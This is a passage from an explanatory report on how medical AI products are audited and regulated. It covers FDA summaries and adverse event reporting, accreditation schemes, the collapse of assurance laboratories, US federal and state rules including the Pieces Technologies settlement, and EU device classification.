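A notified body examines the technical documentation and writes an assessment report, which includes its view of the clinical evaluation. It also writes reports after its periodic audits of the company. These reports are the nearest European equivalent to an independent review of the evidence, and they are confidential. EU law requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and products in the highest risk class, so most AI software is exempt.

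The certificate is much shorter. It lists the manufacturer, the products covered, any conditions and an expiry date. A hospital could use it to check that the hypothetical CT product's approval is still valid, but not to find out whether the assessor had worried about thin bleeds. The hospital could ask the developer for the assessment report, but the developer may refuse.

### What do the public summaries reveal about testing?

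The FDA summaries that Lin and colleagues examined often omit other basic facts about the tests besides patients' ages and ethnicity. The table shows how many of the 691 summaries included each of these facts.

| Information in the summary | Products, out of 691 |
|---|---|
| Study design | 368 |
| Whether the data were old or newly collected | 305 |
| Number of test sites | 127 |
| Effect on efficiency, such as time to treatment | 5 |
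| Effect on patients' health | 3 |

Lin and colleagues found randomised trials for only six of the products whose study design they could identify. Of the 305 summaries that reported when data were collected, 252 described testing that used only previously collected data. Among the few summaries that gave the number of test sites, the median was four. Thirty-one summaries included demographic information, and in 13 of them fewer than a fifth of the participants belonged to a racial or ethnic minority.

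The FDA may have seen more evidence than the summaries contain, but wider searches have found little more about patients' health. A 2026 study that also searched a trial registry and published papers found that 3 of 1,357 cleared AI devices had been tested on patient outcomes (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*).

Japan's regulator publishes its own reviews, which have similar gaps. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* examined the reviews of 20 products. None gave the age, sex and ethnicity of the patients in the tests of the software alone, and 16 gave only the number of cases. One review broke down a lung nodule detector's results by scanner manufacturer, which would help a hospital decide whether to buy the software. Sensitivity was similar on all four makes, at 65% to 69%, but false positives per patient ranged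 from 1.3 on Canon scanners to 2.9 on Siemens scanners.

Poor public evidence may also be a sign of later problems with a device. Ren and colleagues used data from *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* to examine whether recalls were related to the availability of a clinical performance study.

| Clinical performance study | Products | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
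| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Much of this apparently large difference may have other causes. Software sold as part of a physical device was recalled more often than software sold alone (12.1% against 2.1%). After the researchers adjusted for this and other features, products with missing information had an estimated recall rate 1.39 times that of products with a study. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference. The researchers used a lenient standard, counting an association as evidence if it had an 80% probability of being in the stated direction.

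Recalls are also an imperfect measure of how well the AI works. Lin and colleagues found 113 recalls of 40 products. Software caused three-quarters of the recalls, with problems such as flipped images, wrong doses and scans sent to several patients. They list one example for each recalled product, and only one of these describes software with low sensitivity.

### What does the FDA's adverse event database record?

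US law requires device manufacturers to tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, and about malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. For decades, the public could read these reports in a database called MAUDE. In March 2026, the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) to replace its separate databases, and planned to move device reports there by the end of May. Chen reports that the move took place. New reports now appear within about a day, whereas MAUDE was updated monthly or quarterly. The rules on what manufacturers must report have not changed, so research on MAUDE still applies.

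The main study is *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). Its abstract refers to about 950 AI devices, roughly the number the FDA had authorised by August 2024, but the researchers analysed a smaller set of 823 devices, which they linked to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. They counted missing entries and read reports to check whether the categories matched the descriptions.

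A product that identifies microbes in patient samples and a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app together accounted for 63% of the reports. (In the paper's table, the four largest product types together account for 82% of the reports, so its statement that fewer than five devices account for over 98% can't be right.) Radiology products make up most of the FDA's AI list but very few of the reports. The category for software that flags urgent scans, which includes Aidoc's bleeding detector, had two reports.

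#### Missing and misleading entries

| Field | Missing in AI device reports | Missing in device reports generally |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73% may be too high, because the counts in the paper come to 65%, but both figures are well above the 43% for devices generally. The missing location matters most to an auditor, because a model that works well in one hospital can work badly in another.

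The event categories can also be misleading. Manufacturers classed 857 of the reports as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths. Both people who died had used the glucose meter, but neither report contained any sign that the meter was to blame. Some of the meter's reported malfunctions were mistakes by users, such as using expired test strips. By contrast, a hospital monitoring system had only two reports, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts, which could kill a patient.

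Babic and colleagues also object to an injury report from HeartFlow, whose software analyses blood flow in the heart's arteries. A patient got a false negative result and later needed urgent treatment. The company found that one of its analysts had made the mistake, so the researchers argue that the device did not cause the injury. This objection is less convincing because the reporting rules they cite include user error as a possible factor in a reportable event, and an auditor of the whole product, including the analysts' work, would want to know about the mistake.

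Part of the problem is the coding system, in which manufacturers choose from 487 problem codes. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* describes a test of whether language models could assign better codes from the written descriptions. Better codes could help researchers sort existing reports, but not find errors that nobody reported.

#### Why the form misses algorithmic errors

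The form suits a fault that someone can see in one device on one day, such as a cracked pump or a dead battery, but many algorithmic errors become visible only across a group of patients. Babic and colleagues give the example of software that predicts an 80% chance of disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the prediction was not necessarily wrong, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if the software gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its predictions are clearly too high, which no single patient's report could show.

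The hypothetical CT product could fail in the same way. Suppose a new scanner reduces the product's sensitivity from 95% to 85% at a hospital that sees 20 patients with bleeding a month. The expected number of missed bleeds rises from one a month to three. Each miss looks like one of the occasional errors described in the instructions, and if a radiologist finds the bleed in time, there may be no injury to report. Someone would have to compare the misses with the total number of bleeds to notice the change, but the database does not contain that total.

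Other problems are never reported because nobody regards them as events. Doctors who find a product useless and ignore it are unlikely to report a malfunction. A product that works worse for one ethnic group may cause errors that look unremarkable individually.

For the same reasons, products cannot be ranked by their number of reports. Many reports may mean that a product is dangerous, that it is widely used or that its manufacturer reports conscientiously. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, cites a study of 266 reports on machine learning devices in which 16% described harm to a patient, but the share of patients harmed is unknown. A lack of reports does not show that a product is safe. Of the 43 recalled products in Ren and colleagues' study, 22 had no matching adverse event report or European safety notice, although searches by product name may have missed some matches.

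Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers report every three months on changes to the training data or to the conditions in which hospitals use the product. Manufacturers would also check whether similar patients get similar results and how performance differs between groups. The researchers want independent investigators to examine deaths and serious injuries before anyone files a report. Quarterly reports would address the right problem, but manufacturers would need confirmed diagnoses from hospitals to write good ones. Waiting for an investigation could delay an urgent warning, so filing first and correcting the report later would be safer.

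### What does URAC accreditation examine?

URAC is a non-profit that accredits US health plans, pharmacies and other health care businesses. In 2025 it introduced an accreditation for organisations that develop or use health care AI. Developers and users must both meet standards on legal compliance, contracts, privacy, risk analysis and staff. The remaining standards depend on the applicant's role (Griffin, 2026, *URAC Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare (AIHC) Accreditation*).

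A hospital has to show how it tests and monitors AI in its own setting, checks that a product suits its patients, trains staff, and tells people that it uses AI. A developer has to show how it manages data, tests products before release, and deals with declining performance and false findings. It must also tell customers each product's intended use and known limitations.

According to Fierce Healthcare's *URAC starts AI accreditation for users and developers of health AI*, applicants submit information about these plans and practices. An independent board reviews an anonymised version, which should stop it from favouring well-known applicants. URAC does no consulting, so it does not assess its own advice.

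URAC accreditation, like an ISO/IEC 42001 or Joint Commission certificate, is evidence that an organisation has a reasonable system for managing AI, not that any product is accurate. URAC states on its website that accreditation does not certify legal compliance or the safety or effectiveness of an AI system. Buyers should rely on this disclaimer rather than on URAC's promotional material, which is less carefully worded. For example, Griffin, URAC's chief executive, told a meeting of state insurance legislators that accreditation helps hospitals demonstrate that their AI tools "are safe, ethical and effective".

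By September 2026, URAC had accredited eight organisations. They work in areas such as pharmacy, online mental health care and independent medical review, and none is a hospital. No published evidence yet shows whether accredited organisations have safer AI.

### What happened to the independent assurance laboratories?

Assurance laboratories would run products on patient data, which accreditors do not do. In a medical journal in late 2023, leaders of CHAI, the coalition behind the applied model card, proposed a US network of these laboratories. They later spoke of about 30, spread across the country so that the test data would reflect its different populations. The Biden administration supported the idea, partly because the FDA lacked the staff to assess so many products.

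The network never opened, and the plan for it collapsed early in 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* describes an October 2024 meeting where about 80 people from member organisations were still asking who the customers would be, who would pay and how the laboratories would disclose conflicts of interest. At the time, CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, was telling reporters that two laboratories would open by the end of the year.

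Anderson says the reason was lack of demand. CHAI had assumed that hospitals most wanted products tested before they bought them, but hospitals were more worried about monitoring products already in use. One wealthy hospital told him that overseeing a handful of models cost it millions of dollars a year. CHAI turned to recommending companies that sell monitoring and governance software. Such software may be useful for managing a hospital's AI, but it does not replace an independent test.

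CHAI also faced political opposition. In 2024, Republican members of Congress objected to the influence of large technology companies in CHAI. In October 2025, the deputy health secretary and the head of the FDA wrote that CHAI's links to the previous administration made it incapable of impartial guidance, and that they would not make taxpayers fund assurance laboratories. CHAI had already dropped the plan by then, so this criticism cannot explain why it did so.

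A few smaller projects continue the idea. In May 2025, CHAI certified a partnership in which the company BeeKeeperAI tests heart failure models on de-identified records from two medical schools, Icahn in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta. The models run inside a secure system. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* notes that the partnership cannot test how a model would perform at a particular hospital. The American Heart Association is working on a laboratory for heart disease models, and UMass Chan Medical School's *The AI Assurance Lab* describes a single-site laboratory.

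### Who should do the audit?

The best argument for having developers do the audit is their access to the system, which also lets their staff start repairing a fault the day they find it. The hip fracture team audited its own network and published the failures, but it was doing research and had no product to protect. A company's auditors may find a fault a week before a launch, and their managers decide whether anyone outside hears about it. Liu and colleagues recommend auditing jointly with a hospital, which would make a finding harder to hide.

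Hospitals know their own scanners, patients and routines, and they treat the patients whom a faulty product would harm. Their main weakness is a lack of staff and money, as the cost of monitoring at Anderson's wealthy hospital suggests. They can also have a conflict of interest, because the committee that chose an expensive product may be slow to conclude that it was a mistake. If hospitals shared reviewers as well as test data, a product could be reviewed by someone who wasn't involved in buying it.

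Outside firms can develop skills that few hospitals could afford, and can test competing products on the same cases. They can also publish results that a developer would prefer to keep quiet, if their contract allows it. But the developer often chooses and pays them, so an auditor who fails too many products may lose customers to a more lenient one. A certificate is worthless once buyers stop trusting it, which may discourage leniency, but buyers may take years to discover that an auditor was too lenient.

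Paying for an audit through an industry body does not fully solve this. According to slides from CHAI, 75% of its members describe themselves as industry. Fierce Healthcare reports that some start-ups share revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee. These facts don't prove that CHAI's judgements are biased, but they would be reasons for concern if it certified its members' products.

One proposed remedy is to accredit the auditors. Premarket review already does this. The EU uses accredited notified bodies, and in the US the FDA accredits private firms to review some applications before the agency makes the final decision. Of the 903 AI products in Ren and colleagues' study, 437 were eligible for this kind of review. Accreditation can exclude incompetent firms, and the accrediting body can withdraw it from dishonest ones. But it does not change who pays, and notified bodies also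 depend on fees from the manufacturers they assess. A stronger arrangement would have hospitals or a public body choose the auditor and developers pay into a common fund. Developers would object to the cost, which would burden small companies most.

Independent auditors also need access to the products they test. If this access were guaranteed, developers would have to give qualified auditors black-box access even if the developers expected a bad result. BeeKeeperAI's secure system shows that this need not expose the model or patients' identities. But developers take part in it voluntarily, and those with weak products have the most reason to stay away. Hospitals could make test access a condition of purchase, along with the right to share the results with other buyers. A large hospital group could probably insist on these terms, but a small hospital might have to rely on tests that others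 had negotiated.

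## Which audits and documents can be compelled in the United States?

No U.S. federal rule requires an independent audit of a medical AI product that hospitals already use, but several authorities can compel documents, mostly from developers. The table lists the main authorities, along with purchase contracts, which can fill some of the gaps.

| Source of power | Who must comply | What it can compel | Status in December 2026 |
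|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device law | Developers of medical devices | Evidence before sale, internal quality audits, records for inspectors | In force |
| Health IT certification rule | Developers of certified patient record software | Descriptions of predictive tools | Ends on 28 December 2026 |
| Federal non-discrimination rule | Hospitals and others with federal health funding | Reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination | In force |
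| Texas AI law | Developers and users of AI | Documents the attorney general requests after a complaint | In force since January 2026 |
| State consumer protection law | Companies that sell or advertise products | Evidence for advertising claims | In force |
| Purchase contract | The developer and the hospital | Anything they agree, including an independent audit | Depends on the buyer |

### Where does the FDA's authority end?

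The FDA's powers over a developer depend on whether its software is a medical device. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision support software from the definition. The exclusion applies if the software meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests or sensors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
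3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that the professional does not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA changed how it interprets these criteria on 6 January 2026, when it replaced its 2022 guidance with a revised version (Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). Critics of the 2022 version, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that it added conditions not found in the statute (Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). The FDA did not ask for public comments on the revision, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual for changes this important (*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026).

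Three products show where the line falls:

- **The hypothetical CT product is a device.** It analyses images, so it fails the first criterion, even though a radiologist reads every scan.
- **A guideline tool for diabetes is probably not a device.** Suppose it compares a patient's record with a published guideline and lists suitable drugs for the doctor, with the reasons for each. The doctor can check the reasons against the guideline.
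- **A sepsis alert is close to the line.** Epic's model uses patient records instead of images, but staff who get an urgent alert have little time to examine the basis for it.

Two medical AI products with similar purposes can come with very different paperwork. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018 without FDA authorisation. In 2022, FDA guidance gave software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as an example of a device. Another company, Prenosis, obtained authorisation for its sepsis software as a device in April 2024.

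Whether software counts as a device also depends on who uses it. The third criterion covers only advice to health professionals, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's existing policies still apply to device software for patients and caregivers. If the diabetes tool's developer offered the same recommendations directly to patients, the tool could become a device.

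The revised guidance also extends the FDA's enforcement discretion, its practice of not enforcing the rules against some products that legally count as devices. Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave a doctor a single recommendation instead of a list of options was a device. The FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, so auditors cannot count on the developer having an FDA submission or a design history file.

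### What can the FDA demand before a device goes on sale?

The developer of a new device normally has to use one of three routes to bring it to market. Most AI products go through 510(k) clearance, which requires the developer to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The De Novo route is for new kinds of products with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval is for the highest-risk devices.

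The FDA's main power at this stage is to refuse permission to sell. If the CT product's developer submitted only an overall accuracy figure, the reviewer could ask for results by scanner or age group and withhold clearance until they arrived. A hospital has no such power, but it can request a copy of the submission from the FDA under freedom of information law. The agency removes trade secrets and confidential commercial information before releasing it.

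In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on what developers of AI devices should put in their submissions. It recommends that they describe how they collected and labelled the data, how the model works, how it performs in different groups of patients, and how they will monitor the device after sale. The guidance also includes an example model card. A medical algorithmic auditor would collect much the same records.

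The guidance was still a draft in early 2026. Finalising it would make reviewers' expectations clearer to developers but would not make the documents compulsory, because FDA guidance is not binding. Reviewers can already ask for the same information when they need it to judge an application, so a developer that leaves out subgroup results risks a delay, though it would not be penalised for ignoring the draft.

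On 7 January 2026, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). The guidance advised developers to check whether the output was clinically meaningful, whether the software calculated it correctly, and whether it worked in the intended patients. Developers can still organise their evidence this way, and device law still requires evidence, but an auditor can no longer cite the document as current FDA advice.

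### What can the FDA demand after sale?

Device developers must run a quality system with procedures for design, suppliers, complaints and corrections. They must also report certain harms and malfunctions. Since 2 February 2026, the Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR) has set the quality system requirements, and it incorporates the international standard ISO 13485.

The rule does compel one kind of audit, in which the company audits its own quality system at planned intervals. Auditors may not audit their own work, but they can be company employees. They examine procedures, as ISO/IEC 42001 auditors do, and would not have to review the CT product's missed bleeds to find out whether most were thin.

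FDA inspectors can visit the company and examine its records, and the agency can also request records without a visit. The FDA normally inspects makers of the highest-risk devices before sale, but a product cleared through the 510(k) process usually reaches hospitals without an inspection. Companies in the Medical Device Single Audit Program, in which one audit serves several countries' regulators, are exempt from routine FDA inspections. King & Spalding's *The QMSR Goes Live and FDA Implements a New Medical Device Inspection* notes that the FDA can still inspect them if an audit or other information raises concerns.

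Risk management problems were the most common findings in the first inspections under the new rule, followed by problems with outsourcing and complaint handling, according to RAPS's *FDA official details top observations from QMSR inspections*. The figures cover makers of all kinds of devices from February to mid-April 2026. Outsourcing matters for AI because a developer may pay another company to label its scans. An inspector could ask how the developer checked those labels.

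The FDA's usual public response to serious violations is a warning letter. It can also seek fines, seize products or ask a court to stop sales. The agency can order a recall if a device will probably cause serious harm or death. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges in the worst cases.

The FDA's closest power to a compulsory product audit is a postmarket surveillance order, often called a 522 order after its section of the law. The FDA can order a study of certain devices, including those whose failure would probably have serious health consequences. For example, a study might compare the CT product's results with final diagnoses at 20 hospitals. But the FDA has to decide that the study is needed, and the developer normally runs or pays for it under an FDA-approved plan.

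None of these powers lets the FDA require every hospital to test the CT product on its own scanners. The agency regulates devices but generally not how doctors practise medicine. A hospital that uses the product outside its intended use may be taking a serious risk without breaking FDA device rules.

### Can inspectors read internal audit reports?

Before February 2026, the FDA's quality rule exempted internal audit reports, supplier audit reports and management reviews from routine inspection. An inspector could ask a manager to certify that the audits had taken place and that the company had made any necessary corrections, but could not normally read the reports. The new rule has no such exemption. FDA Law Blog's *Understanding FDA's Risk-Based Inspection Model Under QMSR* (2026) states that all three kinds of record must now be available to the FDA.

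The change also applies to old reports. The FDA Group, a consultancy, quotes an FDA official as saying inspectors can look at records from before 2 February, including those the former rule protected. A company that wrote a frank report in 2024, expecting it to stay private, may now have to show it to an inspector.

Ropes & Gray's *A QMSR State of Mind* (2026) found that an older FDA policy against reading internal audit reports in routine inspections was still on the agency's website the day after the new rule took effect. Companies should not rely on that policy, because the new inspection manual lists internal audits among the subjects to examine, and FDA officials have said publicly that inspectors may read the reports.

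Global Key Solutions' *QMSR Changes and What to Expect* explains that the FDA wanted the old exemption to let companies criticise themselves honestly, without fear that an inspector would cite them for it. Under the old rule, an internal auditor who found that nobody had checked the CT product on thin bleeds could write this plainly. Now a manager might ask for vaguer wording, or have the company's lawyers commission the review and claim that it is confidential legal advice.

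The change is smaller than it looks, though the concern is reasonable. Inspectors could already see records of corrections, so they could find evidence of a problem if the company had acted on an audit. Companies with an ISO 13485 certificate also show their internal audits to the certification body. The exemption covered audits of the quality system, whereas test results showing that the product misses thin bleeds belong in the design and risk files, which inspectors could already read.

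No published evidence yet shows whether companies now write less candid reports. The FDA could reduce the incentive to do so by being more lenient with companies that find and fix a fault than with those that ignore one. If an inspector cited a company merely because its auditors found a problem, that would encourage other companies to look less carefully.

Under a 2005 federal law, safety analyses that a hospital prepares for a registered patient safety organisation are generally confidential and protected from use in lawsuits. A hospital could analyse the CT product's missed bleeds under this protection, but it would have to plan what to share, because confidentiality can make it harder to send the full analysis to the developer or other hospitals.

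### The health IT rule that required source attributes

Many predictive tools outside the FDA's authority come with electronic patient record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, sets the criteria for certifying this software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Hospitals need certified software to take part fully in some Medicare programmes, so developers have a strong commercial reason to meet the criteria.

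ONC finalised the HTI-1 rule in December 2023. From January 2025, the rule required certified software to support 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool, similar to the entries in a model card. They cover who developed and funded the tool, its intended use, its training data, its known risks, how the developer checked it for fairness, how well it performed and when the developer would update it.

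The rule reached the most common source of predictive models in US hospitals, the company that supplies their patient record software. But ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024) explains that a developer had to fill in the attributes only for tools it supplied as part of its certified product. ONC's *Decision Support Interventions* states that these included other companies' tools if the developer made them part of that product. If a hospital bought a sepsis tool separately and connected it itself, the rule did not oblige the tool's maker to provide anything.

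Developers could also mark some of the most useful attributes as unavailable, including results from tests on outside data. If Epic had stated that its sepsis model had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 on its own data and that no outside results were available, it could have met the rule without revealing the AUC of 0.63 that researchers found in Michigan. But a hospital would at least have seen that outside results were missing and known to run its own test.

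HTI-1 also required developers to manage the risks of the predictive tools they supplied and to publish a summary of how they did so. It did not require an outsider to test a tool or check its accuracy figures.

#### What HTI-5 removes

ONC finalised the HTI-5 rule on 26 October 2026. It removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria, revises seven and keeps 39. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that, for predictive tools, developers no longer have to provide the source attributes, manage each tool's risks as a condition of certification, or keep reviewing and updating the information.

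ONC's rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), takes effect 60 days after its publication in the Federal Register, except for three amendments that start on 1 January 2027. The Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, gives the publication date as 28 October and the effective date as 28 December 2026. The requirements for predictive tools end when the rule takes effect.

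Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises the three reasons ONC gave: clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms falls under the FDA and the federal non-discrimination rule.

The first reason is probably true, but it supports a smaller change. ONC could have dropped the requirement to show the information inside the patient record and kept a requirement to give it to hospitals. A nurse responding to an alert has no time to read about training data, but a hospital committee choosing the tool does. Nonalgorithmic reports that some commenters on the proposal made this point. A large majority of the comments opposed the removal.

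The third reason is weaker still for tools that are not devices, because the FDA does not review them and the non-discrimination rule does not require them to be accurate. A sepsis alert that missed two-thirds of cases in every group might not violate that rule. In *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), ONC itself advised clinicians to ask for the source attributes and said the information could help them comply with the non-discrimination rule. Hospitals will lose guaranteed access to this information but will still have to comply.

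#### How much does the removal save?

ONC estimates that HTI-5 will save developers $1.55 billion. This is the present value of savings that continue forever, with later years discounted at 7%:

present value = annual saving ÷ discount rate = $108.1 million ÷ 0.07 ≈ $1.54 billion.

The small difference comes from rounding. The figure covers all the changes in the rule, many of which concern old technology, so it does not show how much developers spent on source attributes.

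It also doesn't show whether the health system as a whole will save money. In its proposal, ONC expected the changes to have no costs beyond the time people spent reading the proposal. But a hospital that used to open a list of attributes may now have to ask for the information, wait for an answer and test the tool without it. The $108.1 million a year is about $18,000 for each of the roughly 6,000 US hospitals. One or two difficult product evaluations could cost a hospital that much in staff time, though not every hospital would do them, and many already had to ask vendors for missing documents.

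Hospitals can use contracts to replace part of the rule. Nonalgorithmic suggests purchase agreements that require developers to provide the information about training data, validation and monitoring, and to provide it again with every update. Developers can also keep publishing it voluntarily, for example on CHAI's model card. Small hospitals, which have less power to negotiate, gained most from the rule because it gave every customer the same information.

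### Non-discrimination duties

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which include nearly all hospitals. A 2024 rule applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", whether or not they use AI and whether or not they are medical devices.

Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The health department's civil rights office can investigate complaints, request records and require changes. In serious cases, a hospital could lose its federal funding.

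The rule does not prescribe a test or require hospitals to publish their results. Whether a hospital has acted reasonably depends partly on its size and on what the developer has told it. A small hospital that asked its supplier about bias and got no answer might have done enough, while a large one with its own data scientists might be expected to test the tool.

The duty to identify tools by their inputs would also have missed the best-known example of bias. Impact Pro, the care-management product, used age and sex but not race, and it was biased against Black patients because it predicted cost instead of illness. A hospital that checked only the list of inputs would have looked for bias by age and sex, not race. Comparing the health of Black and white patients with the same score, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, would have been a much better check. The rule's general ban on discrimination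 could still have applied.

### What can the states compel?

Most state laws that affect medical AI require disclosure to patients instead of testing. Since January 2025, a California health facility that uses generative AI to write messages about a patient's condition has had to say so and explain how to reach a person. This does not apply if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. An auditor could check whether the notice appears, but the law does not require anyone to measure how often the messages are wrong.

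Texas gives its attorney general stronger powers. Under an AI law in force since January 2026, the attorney general can demand a description of an AI system's purpose, training data, inputs and outputs, as well as the measures used to evaluate its performance, its known limitations and how it is monitored after release. This resembles the list of source attributes, but the documents go to the attorney general instead of the hospital, and only after someone has complained.

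Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that requires impact assessments for AI used in important decisions, including those about health care. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, so a hospital there should check which version and dates are current. In December 2025, the president also ordered the Justice Department to challenge some state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal a state law, but a successful lawsuit could stop a state from enforcing one.

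#### The Pieces Technologies settlement

States can also act without a special AI law. The Texas attorney general investigated Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, under the state's law against deceptive trade practices and announced a settlement in September 2024. The company's software summarised patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff, and at least four large Texas hospitals were using it.

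The dispute concerned hallucinations, which are statements that an AI system generates without support in the patient's record. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that the company's accuracy figures were probably wrong and may have misled hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing, and the settlement included no fine.

To be 95% confident that the true rate was below the advertised limit of 1 in 100,000, the company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations. If the rate were exactly 1 in 100,000, the chance of finding none in *n* summaries would be about e^(−*n*/100,000), which falls below 5% only when *n* reaches about 300,000. At five minutes per summary, the checking would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person. Software could do some of the checking,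 but someone would have to show that it caught the errors.

The result would also depend on the definition of "severe". If an invented drug allergy counted but a wrong date for an operation did not, the rate could be very low even though the summaries often contained mistakes. Under the settlement, Pieces had to either explain what its advertised measures meant and how it had calculated them, or hire an independent auditor to substantiate its claims. It also had to tell customers about known harmful uses, the kinds of data behind its models and the products' limitations.

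This case is the closest US example of an authority using an independent audit to police claims about a medical AI product. But it bound only one company, which could choose disclosure instead of an audit. The case also depended on a specific published number, and an attorney general has less to test when a vendor describes its software only as "highly accurate".

### How close does US law come to requiring an independent audit?

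FDA inspectors are independent of the developer, but they mainly examine its records and procedures. A postmarket surveillance order can require tests of a particular product, but the developer usually runs them. The non-discrimination rule applies to products in use and lets each hospital choose its own methods. The California and Texas laws described above do not require a routine outside audit either.

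Compulsory independent audits of AI do exist elsewhere in US law. Since 2023, New York City has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year, and employers must publish a summary of the results. A similar rule for hospitals would need better measures than the city's, which compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. For the CT product, equal rates of flagged scans would reveal little, because bleeding is more common in some age groups than in others. An auditor would have to check the product's results against confirmed diagnoses to find missed bleeds and false alarms.

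For now, the most direct way to require an independent audit is by contract, and public buyers can do this too. Medicare is testing AI in six states to help decide whether to approve certain treatments before it pays for them. AI used for payment decisions is not a medical AI product in the sense used here, but the test shows how a buyer can check its vendors. Nonalgorithmic reports that in the first three months, Medicare sent compliance demands to four of its six AI vendors over problems such as late decisions and denials that appeared inaccurate. The public learned of the demands only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

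The records also show why an audit has to cover the people who work with the software. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians then reviewed the rest and approved 22 of every 38, raising the total to 84%. The AI may have been designed to pass uncertain cases to clinicians, so the requests it left for them were not necessarily mistakes. A hospital that wants comparable figures for its own products would need a contract that gives it the AI's original outputs as well as the final decisions.

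## Which audits and documents can be compelled in the European Union and the United Kingdom?

Unlike US law, EU law requires an outside organisation to audit the developers of most medical AI devices every year. But these auditors mainly examine procedures and files, and neither the EU nor the UK requires anyone to test a product at each hospital that uses it.

| Source of power | Who must comply | What it can compel | Status in December 2026 |
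|---|---|---|---|
| EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) | Developers | Technical documentation, notified-body audits, safety reports | In force; a revision is before Parliament and the Council |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Developers and hospitals | Checks on data, logs, human oversight, monitoring | Start on 2 August 2028 for medical devices |
| UK device regulations | Developers | Evidence of conformity, surveillance, incident reports | In force |
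| UK Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021 | Developers and suppliers | Information, corrections, an end to sales | In force |
| UK National Commission's recommendations | Nobody | Nothing | Advice to the regulator |

### How does EU device law class software?

The MDR, which has applied since May 2021, treats software as a device if the developer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, predicting or treating disease in individual patients. It has no equivalent of the US exclusion for decision support that a doctor can check, so the diabetes guideline tool that probably falls outside the FDA's authority would probably be a device in the EU.

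Rule 11 of the MDR sets the class according to the harm that a decision based on the software could cause.

| Possible result of a decision based on the output | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or irreversible deterioration | III |
| Serious deterioration or surgery | IIb |
| Any lesser harm, if the decision concerns diagnosis or treatment | IIa |

Software that monitors the body's processes falls into class IIa, or IIb if a change in what it measures could put the patient in immediate danger. All other medical software is in class I.

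A literal reading of Rule 11 would put the hypothetical CT product in class III, because a patient could die if a scan showing bleeding waited too long to be read. Under EU guidance, the class also depends on how much the software contributes to the decision. Software that diagnoses a critical condition belongs in class III, while software that only steers what clinicians do next belongs in class IIb. The CT product only reorders a reading queue, so it would probably be in class IIb.

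A developer can certify class I software itself. From class IIa upward, it needs a certificate from a notified body. There are two exceptions that an auditor should know about:

- Under the previous EU law, developers could certify much more software themselves. If they met certain deadlines and have not significantly changed the design, they can keep selling these products until the end of 2028. A hospital may therefore own a product with a CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity, that no outsider has assessed.
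- A hospital that builds software for its own patients does not need a notified body if no equivalent product on the market meets those patients' needs. It must document the design and publish a declaration.

### What does a notified body check, and how often?

The notified body audits the developer's quality system. It also reads the technical file of every class III product. For most class IIb devices, it has to read at least one file from each group of similar devices, and for class IIa, at least one from each broader category. It then samples more files in later years.

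If a company sells six class IIa products in the same category, the notified body could issue the certificate after reading the file for one of them. A hospital that wants to buy one of the other five should ask whether the notified body has read that product's file.

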